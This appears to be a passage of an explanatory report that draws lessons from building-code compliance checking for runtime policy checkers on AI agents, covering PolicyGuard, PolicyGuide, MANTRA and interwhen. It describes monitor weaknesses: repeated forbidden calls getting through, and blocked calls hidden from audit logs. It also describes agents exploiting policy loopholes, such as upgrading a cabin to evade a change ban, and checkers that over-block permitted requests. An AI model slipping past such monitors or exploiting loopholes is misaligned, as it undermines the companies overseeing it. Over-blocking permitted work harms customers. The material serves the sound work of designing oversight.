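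People who label agents' behaviour have the same difficulty. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators judging policy compliance on τ²-bench agreed in 65–74% of cases. No automated evaluator did better than a simple rule that called every run compliant, and the strongest language-model judge did worse when it had the policy document. The human labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to the outcome of each run. But judging only the outcome can miss a breach of procedure, such as a missing confirmation, if the run still ends well.

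High agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that two people checked 30 agent runs from the ClawsBench benchmark for policy violations and agreed on 27. A committee of three language models agreed with the human labels on 24 runs, or 80%, but it found only one of the five violations. Labeling every run compliant would have matched the human labels on 25 runs.

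Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

For the committee, chance agreement is about 0.767, so $\kappa = (0.800 - 0.767)/(1 - 0.767) \approx 0.14$, compared with 0.52 for the two people. Kappa summarizes agreement better than the raw percentage, but with only five violations it is a rough estimate, and it doesn't show why people disagreed.

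Real companies may have more trouble than these tests suggest. According to *DRIP-R* (2026), a retail benchmark about unclear policies, most other benchmarks use short, invented policies in clean language.

### Ways to settle a reading

Benchmark maintainers can remove a disputed task. The cleaned-up airline test in Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* leaves out tasks with known faults, including some whose answer keys require cancellations that the policy forbids. An airline has to handle every customer's request, so it needs a way to choose between conflicting readings of its policy.

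**An official with final authority** can decide quickly. In Utah, each municipality's building official has the last word on the code unless the permit holder appeals. The quality of the decision depends on the official, and Utah doesn't require building officials to show that they understand the code. In practice most do. The Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review examined the records of 32 officials and found that 31 were fully licensed inspectors. It recommended licensing building officials as well. Because each municipality has its own official, interpretations can be consistent within a town but differ between towns.

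Appeals can correct an official's mistakes if people are willing to file them. A city appeals board in Utah can take 90 days to decide. Builders told the Office that it was often cheaper to comply with a doubtful reading of the code than to wait, and that an appeal might damage their relationship with the inspectors. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the decisions are good.

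**Published interpretations** let one decision guide everyone. The Office proposed that a state commission collect data on disputed clauses and issue guidance, then ask the legislature to amend any clause that kept causing trouble. The AutoCodes project planned something similar for software. By May 2013, according to AECCafe (2013), the project was turning the two chapters into machine-readable rules and working out how the International Code Council could certify that they matched the code. A certified rule set would in effect be a published interpretation that a computer can run. It would probably still need approval from local officials, because they have authority over how to interpret the code in their own municipality.

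Waiting for a court is rarely practical. Australian courts have the final say on what a statute means, but Witt and colleagues explain that courts can rule only on an actual dispute and can't advise a programmer beforehand. The programmer has to choose a reading and may learn years later that it was wrong. Australia's "robodebt" system, which automated the recovery of welfare overpayments, contained legal errors of this kind. The government wrongly demanded money hundreds of thousands of times, and a class action led to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

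**A majority vote** is easy to hold when several experts are available. If five experts each have a 70% chance of choosing the right reading, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But experts with the same training often make the same mistakes, and five runs of one language model are even less independent. The NOMOS rule that wrongly blocked cabin upgrades passed such a vote. The resulting rule also doesn't show how close the decision was, since a three-to-two split produces the same rule as a unanimous vote.

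**Recorded dissent** preserves that information. It can't settle the question alone, because a checker has to apply one reading. But it makes a bad decision easier to find and reverse. Yu and colleagues did something like this when they published their results under both readings of the confirmation clause. An airline could record which reading it chose, who chose it and why, and a few cases where the two readings give different verdicts. If customers later complained about too many confirmation requests, the airline could run the rejected reading on old conversations and see which calls that reading would have allowed.

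These methods work well together. For most clauses, one person could decide the meaning after hearing from the experts, publish the decision with any dissent, and give employees and customers a quick way to challenge it. A vote is more useful for finding out whether experts disagree about a clause than for deciding what it means.

### Who decides what an agent's policy means

The law determines who interprets a building code. For an agent's policy, the company that wrote it is the obvious authority, but the engineer who encodes a clause often has to choose an interpretation first. Yu and colleagues settled a question the policy left open when they made each "yes" authorise one attempted change. That was reasonable in an experiment with a fictional airline, but at a real airline the choice would affect how many questions customers have to answer, and the managers responsible for customer service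 might never learn that an engineer had made it.

Some choices also affect revenue. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* reports that agents disagree about whether a customer with a basic economy ticket can upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights. One could argue that the upgraded ticket is no longer basic economy, or that the customer is evading the ban on changes. Benchmarks normally accept only one answer, so an agent with a defensible reading can lose points. The paper recommends checking the clauses for gaps in advance, then searching agents' traces for disagreements that the first review missed. An airline could use the same method to find questions that its managers should decide, such as whether to sell upgrades that remove the restriction.

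The company can decide how often its agent asks for confirmation, but it can't remove a customer's legal right to a refund by encoding a narrower reading of that right in its software. Witt and colleagues similarly regard encoded statutes as one interpretation of the law, with no official authority.

A company also saves money when it reads its own refund rules narrowly, and customers usually can't see how it has encoded them. Utah's experience suggests that when an interpreter has little oversight and the appeals process is weak, people can end up paying for doubtful decisions. So it would be sensible for someone outside the team that pays refunds to review refund complaints.

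Each clause needs a named owner who can answer questions about it, such as the legal department for refunds and the head of customer service for confirmations. The company also has to choose what the checker does while a question is unanswered. For the confirmation clause, the stricter reading is a safe temporary choice because the customer only has to say "yes" one more time. For a refund clause, the stricter reading could deny people money they are owed, so an employee should decide those cases until the owner has settled the meaning.

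## Running the checker and acting on its results

Once each clause has an owner and an agreed meaning, the checker can be run on real cases. Someone then has to decide what to do about each result, update the rules when the policy changes, and take responsibility for the checker's mistakes. Building regulators have faced these problems for decades, and few have brought a checker into everyday use.

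### Why so few building checkers are in use

*Lessons Learned on Adopting Automated Compliance Checking in the AEC Industry* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2023) examines recent attempts to introduce building checkers around the world. The researchers held 18 interviews with 20 experts from eight countries, and collected documents and product information about each attempt. They identified the 12 factors that most influence adoption and concluded that governments should help through funding, policies and incentives. The interviews record what experienced people think matters, so they can't establish how much difference a subsidy would make.

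The same project produced *Roadmap for Automated Compliance Checking Adoption in New Zealand Offsite Manufacturing Industry* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which includes a survey of 44 people in the industry that makes parts of buildings in factories. Only 3% had automated compliance checking in their design process, and another 53% thought it would be useful but had no plans for it. 62% said one barrier was that the authorities that approve buildings did not yet accept building models. A firm gains much less from checking a model if it still has to submit drawings. The roadmap also mentions DesignCheck, an early-2000s Australian checker for accessibility rules. The industry never adopted it, and development stopped.

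Fuchs, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Automated Compliance Checking*, interviewed regulators and checking experts from around the world. The interviewees named ambiguous terms, inconsistencies, and balancing human oversight with automated decisions among their main difficulties. A team can work on the first two while it writes the rules, but the third becomes pressing when the checker's verdicts start to affect people.

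*Institutionalizing automated compliance checking (ACC)* (Cheung, Hradil and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers in several European countries using their rules, building models, execution logs and comments from the people involved. Adoption was strongest where the checker fitted into existing work and operated as a mature service, and where responsibilities were clearly divided. An accurate checker can therefore fail if nobody is responsible for using it.

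### Britain's plan for 2025

In 2019 the D-COM network, a group of 14 British organisations led by Cardiff University, published a six-year roadmap for automated checking, with four phases covering research, a pilot, industrialisation and commercial adoption. By 2025 the country was supposed to be on "the verge of mass industrialisation". Most people the network surveyed thought automation was feasible and desirable, although some wanted human oversight.

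In Construction Management's *Can building control go digital?*, D-COM members Thomas Beach and Nick Nisbet describe building software with Solibri to check rules on fire safety, accessibility and energy efficiency. By 2022 they had tested it on real buildings. Beach says it worked very well compared with manual checks, but gives no error rates. The work stopped when the grant ended and the organisation that had funded it closed. In about mid-2025, applicants were still submitting PDFs, even for buildings they had designed as three-dimensional models.

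D-COM had blamed the earlier lack of adoption on immature building data, but Beach later gave a financial explanation. Local authorities and private inspectors pay for assessing applications, while central government only writes the regulations, so the cost of assessment "does not even appear on the radar" of the people who could change the system. Beach and Nisbet have spent years promoting automated checking and may underrate other obstacles. But they point out that the governments of Finland and Estonia, which are further ahead, are paying Solibri to develop the software.

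A company could create the same problem with an agent checker. If the engineering department pays for it and the refunds department gets the savings, the engineers have little reason to keep it running.

### Singapore's CORENET X

Singapore has a working public system, CORENET X, though it does less automatic checking than its history might suggest. Under the old process, a building project typically needed more than 20 separate approvals from eight agencies. CORENET X replaces these with three joint submissions (CORENET X, *About the New Submission Process*). Firms have to coordinate their designs before submitting them, according to a circular from the Building and Construction Authority (BCA, 2023).

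The system opened to its first users in December 2023. The government then postponed the date from which firms had to use it. The table compares an early CORENET X circular with BCA's *Circular for updates to CORENET X implementation plan*.

| Projects | Original deadline | Revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New, at least 30,000 square metres | April 2025 | October 2025 |
| New, smaller | April 2025 | October 2026 |
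| Already under way | First half of 2026 | October 2027 |

Some firms had asked for more time to change their internal processes, and small consultancies had not had enough projects to practise on, according to BCA's *Construction demand to remain strong for 2025*. The authority later changed the plan for small projects again, after its review found that large projects benefit most because they involve more agencies. For small projects, the costs of compulsory use "may outweigh the benefits", according to BCA's *New study shows cost and manpower savings from Design for Maintainability measures*. The requirement from October 2026 therefore depends on a project's floor area.

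Shortly before the first deadline, more than 50 projects involving 100 firms had used the platform. Singapore Law Watch's *New licensing regime from 2028 for supervision of large scale building works* reports the minister as saying that 97% of them could save up to 20% of the time needed for approvals, which could include savings close to zero. Most of the benefit probably came from combining the agencies' reviews, because the platform's Model Checker was first built to test files rather than compliance. CORENET X is good evidence that a government can get firms to submit building models, but so far it provides little evidence of how well software can apply a whole code.

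Singapore's decision to start with the largest projects seems worth copying. An airline could first check agent plans that involve refunds and cancellations, where mistakes are expensive, and add seat preferences later.

### Hidden rules, upkeep and wrong approvals

Solibri stores its rules in its own format for commercial reasons, according to Construction Management. ACCORD, a European research project that Beach and Nisbet worked on, developed an open format for rules that Solibri can import. An authority that writes its rules in the open format can read them and take them to another vendor. It still can't see how the vendor's software measures, say, the distance to an exit, so it also needs test buildings with known answers.

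If the checker is a language model, you can't predict exactly from its instructions how it will treat an unusual case, and its verdicts may change when the developer updates the model. The airline should record which version it uses and rerun its test cases before switching to another.

Building codes change regularly, so encoded rules need a permanent maintainer. In the New Zealand roadmap, Zou and colleagues assign this job to the government and the approving authorities, and have an outside body check the quality of the digital code. They also call for a standard procedure for bringing in human experts when the software produces an error or a conflict.

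Automated checking can still leave much of the work to people. *Computerising the New Zealand Building Code for automated compliance audit* (Dimyadi, Fernando and colleagues, 2020) found that a partly automated process could encode up to 80% of the prescriptive text in a set of priority documents. Only about half of those rules could run without human intervention, or roughly 40% of the text at best. After an amendment, people have to update the encoded rules and learn how to handle the parts the software can't decide.

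Suppose an airline extends its free-cancellation period from 24 to 48 hours. A stored rule will keep blocking free cancellations on the second day until an engineer changes it. A language model that reads the current policy will have the new limit immediately, but its stored checklist may still contain the 24-hour limit. The airline can avoid these mismatches by giving the policy, the rules and the test cases one version number and releasing them together.

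Responsibility for a wrong approval depends partly on whether the software was meant to advise or decide. The D-COM network separated advisory checkers, which inform a design, from decisive ones, which determine whether it complies. An official who receives advice still makes the decision and can reasonably be asked to defend it. With a decisive checker, there may be no official making the decision, so someone has to accept responsibility before the first approval. D-COM also wanted an "audit trail of responsibility" that would record who had supplied the data and where a design departed from the rules.

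An airline will usually have to correct a mistake that affects a customer, whatever caused it. Within the company, responsibility should depend on the cause. The clause's owner should answer for a bad interpretation, and the engineer for code that doesn't match the interpretation. A manager who turns off a rule should answer for whatever happens while it is off.

### Advising, blocking, asking or reporting

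The ACCORD project described six levels of automation for building permits, which Bertels and Bobev, in *Automated and Data-driven approaches to address compliance challenges*, summarise:

1. People do everything.
2. Software handles the submission of information.
3. Software also checks that the information is complete.
4. Software assesses some important parts of the application.
5. Software assesses the whole application, and a person gives final approval.
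6. Software does everything.

A company doesn't have to choose one level for its whole agent policy. It can choose a different response for each clause:

| Response | What happens to the call | Good use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The agent gets a warning and decides whether to continue | Long procedures in which the agent may forget a step | The agent can ignore the warning |
| Block | The call doesn't run | Clear clauses whose violation is expensive or permanent | A false block stops a permitted action |
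| Ask for approval | The call waits for an employee | Large payments and unusual cases | The customer waits, and the employee may approve carelessly |
| Report afterwards | The call runs, and the checker records its verdict | Small, reversible actions and new rules on trial | The company finds out too late to prevent harm |

One complaint about automated checking is that it would reject unusual buildings that satisfy a regulation's purpose. The usual answer, which Nisbet also gives, is human approval. But an approval step does little if the person can't make a real decision. Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, warns that people overseeing automated decisions can end up as "warm bodies". An employee who approves an agent's refunds needs the relevant facts, enough time to read them, and permission to say no.

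Reporting afterwards is useful for testing a new rule. The airline can run the rule for a month without blocking any calls, examine the ones it would have blocked, and enforce it only if most were real violations.

### PolicyGuard and the cost of reading the conversation

The company also has to choose whether to check calls with fixed rules or a language model. *PolicyGuard* tested a language model that reads the policy, the whole conversation and a checklist for the function before each call that would change the database. The model marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent feedback on what is missing, such as the customer's agreement.

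The researchers compared this with ToolGuard, a set of fixed Python checks that can look up records but couldn't read the conversation in this test. The table shows the share of the 50 τ²-bench airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts:

| Agent's model | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
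| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard used the same model as the agent in each case. Most of its gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse a request. With PolicyGuard, all three agents succeeded on every attempt at these tasks. On the 26 tasks that required a change, its effect was small enough to be due to chance. On those same tasks, ToolGuard reduced the Claude agent's success rate from 50% to 19%.

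The checker needed access to the conversation. When the researchers hid the dialogue from a version of PolicyGuard that had no checklist, all 104 runs that required a change failed. The checker couldn't determine whether a customer had agreed, so it couldn't recognise a permitted change.

*PolicyGuard* also gives examples of its checker's mistakes. One customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the checker blocked the call because the reply wasn't simply "yes". The agent completed that task in one of four attempts with the checker and in all four without it. In another case, the checker accepted the agent's statement that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 charge, but the booking software rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. A fixed rule that looked up the balance would have avoided the second mistake.

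A language model had written the checklist, and the researchers compared it with the original policy by hand. Of the policy's 43 requirements, the checklist included 34 exactly and eight partly. It omitted the ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. It also allowed some customers three free bags instead of four. The checker's instructions still included the original policy, which could limit the effect of these errors, but the model might still miss a conflict between the two.

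### Speed, repeatability and total cost

Fixed rules are much faster. The NOMOS rules take microseconds, while PolicyGuard's median delay for an approved call was 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4 and 19.2 seconds with Gemini. These figures include the time needed to carry out the call. Over a whole conversation, PolicyGuard added an average of 13 to 45 seconds, which includes the extra messages after a block:

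| Agent's model | Cost of 200 conversations: no checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Average time: no checker | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | $10.83 | $11.67 | $13.08 | 32.4 s | 45.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $47.07 | $58.76 | $50.26 | 38.7 s | 57.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $18.48 | $21.45 | $19.86 | 67.5 s | 112.3 s |

PolicyGuard added less than two cents per conversation. ToolGuard cost more with Claude and Gemini, even though its checks don't need a language model. This is probably because it blocked 71–79% of attempted changes and returned only a fixed error message, so the agents kept trying. PolicyGuard blocked 37–58% and returned instructions on what to do next. A company that compares only the price of each check would miss the cost of retries.

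A smaller model can do the checking too. When GPT 5.4-mini replaced GPT 5.4 as the checker, the median delay fell to 2.6 seconds and conversations took about as long as they did without a checker. But the share of tasks completed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 52%.

Fixed rules also give more repeatable results. With ToolGuard, the Claude agent succeeded in 58.5% of single attempts and completed 58.0% of tasks in all four attempts, so nearly the same tasks succeeded each time. With PolicyGuard, the figures were 84.5% and 78.0%. PolicyGuard's results varied more, but they were better on both measures because ToolGuard repeated the same false blocks.

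Nisbet prefers rules for checking buildings because they leave a full audit trail and because different AI models can't be trusted to give the same answer. These are good reasons to use fixed code wherever it can get all the facts, but weaker reasons to use it to interpret a customer's reply, since code that searches for the word "yes" would give a repeatable but often wrong answer.

### Guiding the agent before it makes a mistake

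PolicyGuard acts only when an agent tries to change the database. In the telecom tasks, the customer makes many of the changes on their own phone, so an agent can skip several required steps without triggering a check. Kang, Yu and Hwang, who also built PolicyGuard, tried to solve this in *POLICYGUIDE* (2026) by guiding the agent throughout the conversation.

The PolicyGuide system first turns the policy into a graph of steps and decisions. One path might go from identifying the customer to diagnosing the fault, suggesting a repair and confirming that it worked. Before the agent answers each message, a language model works out which step each of the customer's requests has reached and tells the agent what to do next. Ordinary code stores each request's position in the graph, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it.

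The table gives the share of tasks completed in all four attempts, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker:

| Tasks | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The average across the three domains rose from 42% to 62%, mostly because of telecom. Kang and colleagues classified 54% of the telecom requirements as steps that must follow the result of an earlier step, compared with about 5% for airline and 4% for retail. The retail gains could be due to chance. On the airline tasks that called for a refusal, PolicyGuide scored 92%, slightly worse than PolicyGuard's 100%.

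The guidance cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per conversation, and conversations took more than five times as long. In retail, the average rose from about 35 seconds to more than three minutes. For airline tasks, PolicyGuide cost about $0.40 per conversation, roughly 35 times what PolicyGuard added, although the two papers measured cost differently. The extra money and time may be worth spending on a long technical-support call, but would be hard to justify for a customer who wants to add a suitcase.

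PolicyGuide also can't guarantee the agent obeys. If the agent tries to make a change too early, the system removes the call and explains the missing step. It then stops intercepting calls until the customer's next message, so if the agent immediately repeats the forbidden call, it will go through. The conversation also continues if the language model that does the checking fails. A company that uses PolicyGuide for advice still needs a separate blocking rule for any clause the agent must never break.

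All the models in these tests are now several versions old. Newer models would probably break fewer rules without help and make better checkers, so the gains may not be the same size with them.

### When most blocks are mistakes

A checker can be highly accurate even when most of the calls it blocks are permitted. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 calls, 20 of which break the rules. The checker catches 95% of the violations and wrongly blocks 3% of the permitted calls, so it blocks 19 violations and about 29 permitted calls.

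| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that break the rules | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Permitted calls | 29.4 | 950.6 | 980 |
| **Total** | **48.4** | **951.6** | **1,000** |

The checker stops about 48 calls, and about 29 of them were permitted. So 61% of the blocks are mistakes. If $v$ is the share of calls that break the rules, $c$ the share of violations the checker catches and $b$ the share of permitted calls it blocks, then

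$$\text{share of blocks that are mistakes} = \frac{(1-v)\,b}{(1-v)\,b + v\,c}.$$

Permitted calls outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more blocks than the violations do. Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 29.4 | 61% |
| The checker catches every violation | 20 | 29.4 | 60% |
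| It wrongly blocks 1% of permitted calls | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| A better agent breaks the rules only 5 times | 4.8 | 29.9 | 86% |

The last row shows that as the agent improves, the same checker prevents fewer violations but causes just as many false blocks, so it looks worse to everyone who deals with it.

Suppose the airline sends every blocked call to an employee for review. At 10,000 calls a day, about 484 would need review. At three minutes each, this would be full-time work for three people. An employee who allowed every call without reviewing it would be right in 61% of cases and spend less time on the work.

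If the reviewers' attention slipped and they recognised only 15 of the 19 violations in each batch of 48, five of the original 20 would get through, and the system would catch 75% instead of 95%. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly attention slips when people review the output of agent checkers. An airline could find out by adding a few known violations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers notice.

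False blocks also create pressure to switch the checker off. The 29 customers with permitted requests may complain, while nobody notices the 19 violations that didn't happen. A simple comparison can help here. The checker prevents 19 violations at the price of 29.4 false blocks, so it is worth keeping if

$$\frac{\text{average cost of a violation}}{\text{average cost of a false block}} > \frac{29.4}{19} \approx 1.5,$$

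ignoring the checker's running costs. If a false block means that the agent has to ask one more question, almost any serious violation costs more than that. If it loses a $400 booking, a rule against a trivial mistake may not be worth enforcing.

How much a block harms a task depends heavily on whether the agent can recover. In tasks that required a change, *PolicyGuard* blocked 95 of the 233 calls that the GPT 5.4 agent attempted, yet the agent completed as many of these tasks in all four attempts as it did without a checker. Many of those blocks may have been correct, since the agent could have skipped a step. They added about four messages to each conversation, compared with six for ToolGuard.

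The airline should make this comparison for each rule separately, because one bad rule can cause most of the complaints. It can then change that rule from blocking to reporting and leave the others alone. Whoever makes the change should record the reason and set a date to review it, or a temporary exception may become permanent.

### What a useful report contains

In an imagined example from the D-COM network, a building manager is comparing bids to refurbish a student residence. The checker finds that one bid doesn't explain how the main doors will close themselves and that another proposes a substandard finish for the internal doors. It drafts an email asking each bidder for clarification and citing the exact clause, the relevant phrase and the bidder's figures. The bidders can then see whether to supply a missing fact, change the design or argue that the checker is wrong.

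An agent checker's report should make the same things possible. Here is an invented one for a customer who wants to move a basic economy booking to a later flight:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Blocked |
| Clause | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" (policy version 12) |
| Facts used | The reservation record lists the ticket as basic economy, and the requested flight differs from the booked one |
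| Reading applied | The ban covers changes of flight but not changes of cabin; the head of customer service approved this reading in March |
| Not checked | Whether the airline has promised this customer an exception |
| Next step | Check whether the customer can cancel and make a new booking |

The facts should come directly from the records, with the time of each lookup. If a language model retells them, the report may repeat the model's mistakes, as with the gift card. The reading matters because an employee who knows only the clause might think the checker also bans cabin upgrades.

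People easily forget what the checker didn't examine. "No violations found" sounds like approval of the whole design, but in the New Zealand study no more than about 40% of the prescriptive text could have run without a person's help. A better summary would be "12 of 20 requirements passed, and 8 were not checked", followed by a list of the eight. Similarly, if the company records details only for the calls that the agent checker blocks, it will have little to examine when a customer later complains about one it allowed.

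The company also has to keep the reports where people will look for them. *PolicyGuard* moves a blocked call from the main conversation record to a separate log, whereas ToolGuard leaves blocked calls in the main record. An auditor who read only the conversation would conclude that an agent under PolicyGuard had never attempted the forbidden change. Giving both records the same reference number would let the auditor match them.

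## How an agent's actions differ from a finished building design

A plan reviewer can inspect every room in a submitted design before construction starts, and the drawings don't change during the review. An agent checker usually has to judge each tool call individually, before anyone knows what the agent will do next. Methods that depend on a complete, fixed design may therefore fail for agents. But some things that are hard to check in a building are easy to check in an agent.

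### Three verdicts on an unfinished trace

Runtime verification is the study of how to check a program's behaviour while it runs. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, describes a monitor that sees only the beginning of a run and answers "true", "false" or "?". If $u$ is an agent's trace so far, the three verdicts on a rule are

$$\text{verdict}(u) = \begin{cases} \text{violated} & \text{if every continuation of } u \text{ breaks the rule}, \\ \text{satisfied} & \text{if every continuation of } u \text{ obeys the rule}, \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise}. \end{cases}$$

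A continuation is anything the agent could still do, including stopping. No continuation can change the first two verdicts. For example, if the agent cancels a booking without the customer's consent, it has broken the confirmation clause, whatever it does afterwards.

A prohibition, such as the ban on changing basic economy flights, usually stays undecided until the agent breaks it or the task ends. A duty, such as telling the customer the refund amount, stays undecided until the agent performs it or the task ends. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a finer scheme, in which an unbroken prohibition is "presumably true" and an unperformed duty is "presumably false". An airline could use the "presumably false" rules to remind the agent of its outstanding duties before it closes the conversation.

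Another lookup can often resolve an "unknown" verdict, which means a fact is missing, but only later events can resolve an "undecided" one. A checker that held every call until those events happened would never let the agent do anything.

### Order, running totals and consent

Drawings show what to build but rarely in what order, so building checkers offer little guidance on rules about sequence. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a checker designed for such rules. A language model reads the user's request and writes down the sequences of calls the agent may make. The checker then allows a new call only if it and the calls before it form the beginning of a permitted sequence. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It can then send money only to a sender in that list, and only in an amount that appears there.

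Checking a limit on a running total takes more than knowing the order of the actions. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund each customer up to $500 a day, and a manager must approve anything beyond that. A customer returns a $300 coat and $280 boots, for a total of $580.

| Event | Check of this call alone | Total for the day | Verdict on the daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day begins | – | $0 | Undecided |
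| The agent refunds the coat | $300 is under $500, so allow | $300 | Undecided |
| The agent tries to refund the boots | $280 is under $500, so allow | $580 if the call runs | Violated if the call runs |
| The checker blocks the call, and the day ends | – | $300 | Satisfied |

A checker that looks at each refund separately would allow both. The correct test for a new refund $r$, when the agent has already refunded $S$ and the limit is $L$, is

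$$S + r \le L.$$

$S$ is easy to compute but takes some care to keep accurate. The checker should count only refunds that succeeded. But if the agent sends both requests at once, each could be checked against a total of zero, so the checker has to reserve the money when it allows a call and release it if the refund fails. It also needs the shop's records, since another agent or an employee may have refunded the same customer that morning.

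Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, call this a "cumulative sum violation". They point out that the total must be tracked for the right person or company, because a customer with two accounts can get around a limit applied to each account separately. They also describe a workflow that checks a limit correctly but too early. An insurer must refer any business with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the check passes. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but the workflow doesn't repeat the check. The paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment, but the arithmetic shows that more accurate individual checks wouldn't help.

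Building codes use totals too, such as the number of people that a floor's exits must serve. A reviewer can add those up from the finished drawings. A system that checks an agent's actions should likewise calculate totals from the original records, but it also has to decide when to calculate them, which building reviewers don't.

A building permit covers the whole approved design for as long as it is valid, while a customer's "yes" to an agent may cover only one action. A rule that only requires a "yes" before a change can't enforce that limit, because every later change also comes after the first "yes". The checker that Yu and colleagues built enforces it by using up each "yes" on one attempted change.

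Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuide, which checks consent together with the other conditions for each function. They tell the language model that judges these conditions not to add its own, which should reduce the number of actions blocked by mistake.

### Checking traces after and during a task

One way to avoid the problem of unfinished traces is to grade each trace only after the agent has finished. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this, using tests it generates from a procedural manual. One manual covers buying office hardware. If the monitor an employee wants is in stock, the agent must check the inventory and then assign someone to fetch it from the warehouse, and must not create a purchase order.

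A language model writes the checks for each test. A check can require a call, forbid one, or set the order of two calls, and the order can be conditional or compulsory:

- `after` is conditional. If the agent assigns a warehouse worker, it must have checked the inventory first. A trace in which it never assigns anyone passes.
- `follows` is compulsory. The agent must make both calls, in that order.

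A live checker can enforce the conditional rule by blocking the assignment, but blocking calls can't make the agent perform a duty.

Since the language model may misread the manual, MANTRA also has it write a separate description of what each function needs and changes. A logic solver called Z3 then searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the description disagree. The system uses each disagreement to repair one or the other, for up to five rounds. Of 703 generated tests, 285 across six domains remained after this process and a final human inspection. The solver would miss any mistake shared by the checks and the description, though the researchers found none. It would also miss a conflict that appears only after more than 16 calls.

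Anand and colleagues ran six language models five times on every test, and none followed the procedures very reliably. The agents failed 10,895 checks, and 76% of these failures involved a missing call. Blocking can prevent some of these failures, such as assigning a warehouse worker without an inventory check. But if the agent never makes a required call, there is nothing to block, and the checker can report the omission only when the agent tries to finish. Newer models probably omit fewer steps.

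*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checks the trace while the agent is still working. Each rule returns true, false or unknown. In reasoning tasks such as mazes, a copy of the model periodically reads the reasoning so far and extracts the facts the rules need. The checks run alongside the agent and interrupt it only when they find a violation, but calls that change data have to wait for their checks. After five failed corrections, the system returns no solution.

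Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the checking code from the policy. The table shows the average success rate on the τ²-bench telecom tasks, over four attempts, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the agent:

| Checks in force | Agent has all the customer's information and tools | Agent has to guide a simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| Rules from the policy | 42.1% | 41.2% |
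| Also rules learned from past traces | 71.1% | Not reported |
| Also a list of calls the request should lead to | 87.7% | 55.3% |

In the first column, the written policy accounts for only ten of the 55 points gained. Some of the rest may come from fitting the checks to the benchmark. For example, the policy let the agent add "at most" 2GB of data to a customer's plan, but the researchers found by reading traces that the benchmark required exactly 2GB. An agent that added 1GB would have obeyed the policy and failed the task. The last 17 points came from a small model that read the request and listed the calls the agent should make. That check looks for omissions, so its success fits the pattern that Anand and colleagues found.

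On a set of travel tasks, the full set of checks raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 17.0% to 23.0%, but raised the score of GPT-5.4, a stronger model, only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

Bhat and colleagues use "unknown" both for missing facts and for events that haven't happened yet, and they define a trace as compliant if no rule returns "false". A trace can therefore pass even when facts are missing, so a company that copied this definition would have to add its own rule for calls with missing facts.

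### Where model checking, static analysis and monitoring fit

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. They compare several methods, three of which matter most here:

| Method | What it examines | When | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every possible run of a simplified model of the agent's plan | Before the agent acts | The number of possible runs grows too fast for long tasks |
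| Static analysis | A fixed diagram of the agent's workflow, or its code | Before the agent acts | It can't cover plans that the agent invents along the way |
| Runtime monitoring | Each action the agent attempts | During the task | It can't judge actions that the agent hasn't chosen yet |

Interwhen is a form of runtime monitoring. MANTRA grades finished traces and uses a limited kind of model checking to test its own checks. The survey reports that verified systems have so far handled plans of about 5 to 30 actions, whereas a hard programming task can take hundreds of actions.

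Static analysis most closely resembles plan review because both can examine the whole design before anything is built or run. It works well within its limits. According to the survey, one tool checked 18 agent workflows and found that 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval. The tool can check a diagram with 5,000 steps in under a second. The lessons from checking buildings should therefore transfer better to agents that follow a fixed workflow than to agents that make up their own plans.

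Dantas and colleagues also conclude in their survey that specification, the step of turning written requirements into formal rules, is the main bottleneck, a lesson that doesn't depend on time. In one benchmark, GPT-4o's translations of planning problem descriptions into a formal language were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o is now very old, and the benchmark used planning problems rather than company policies. Still, agent researchers have reached the same view as those who complained that building-code research neglects interpretation.

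### When an approved plan meets unexpected facts

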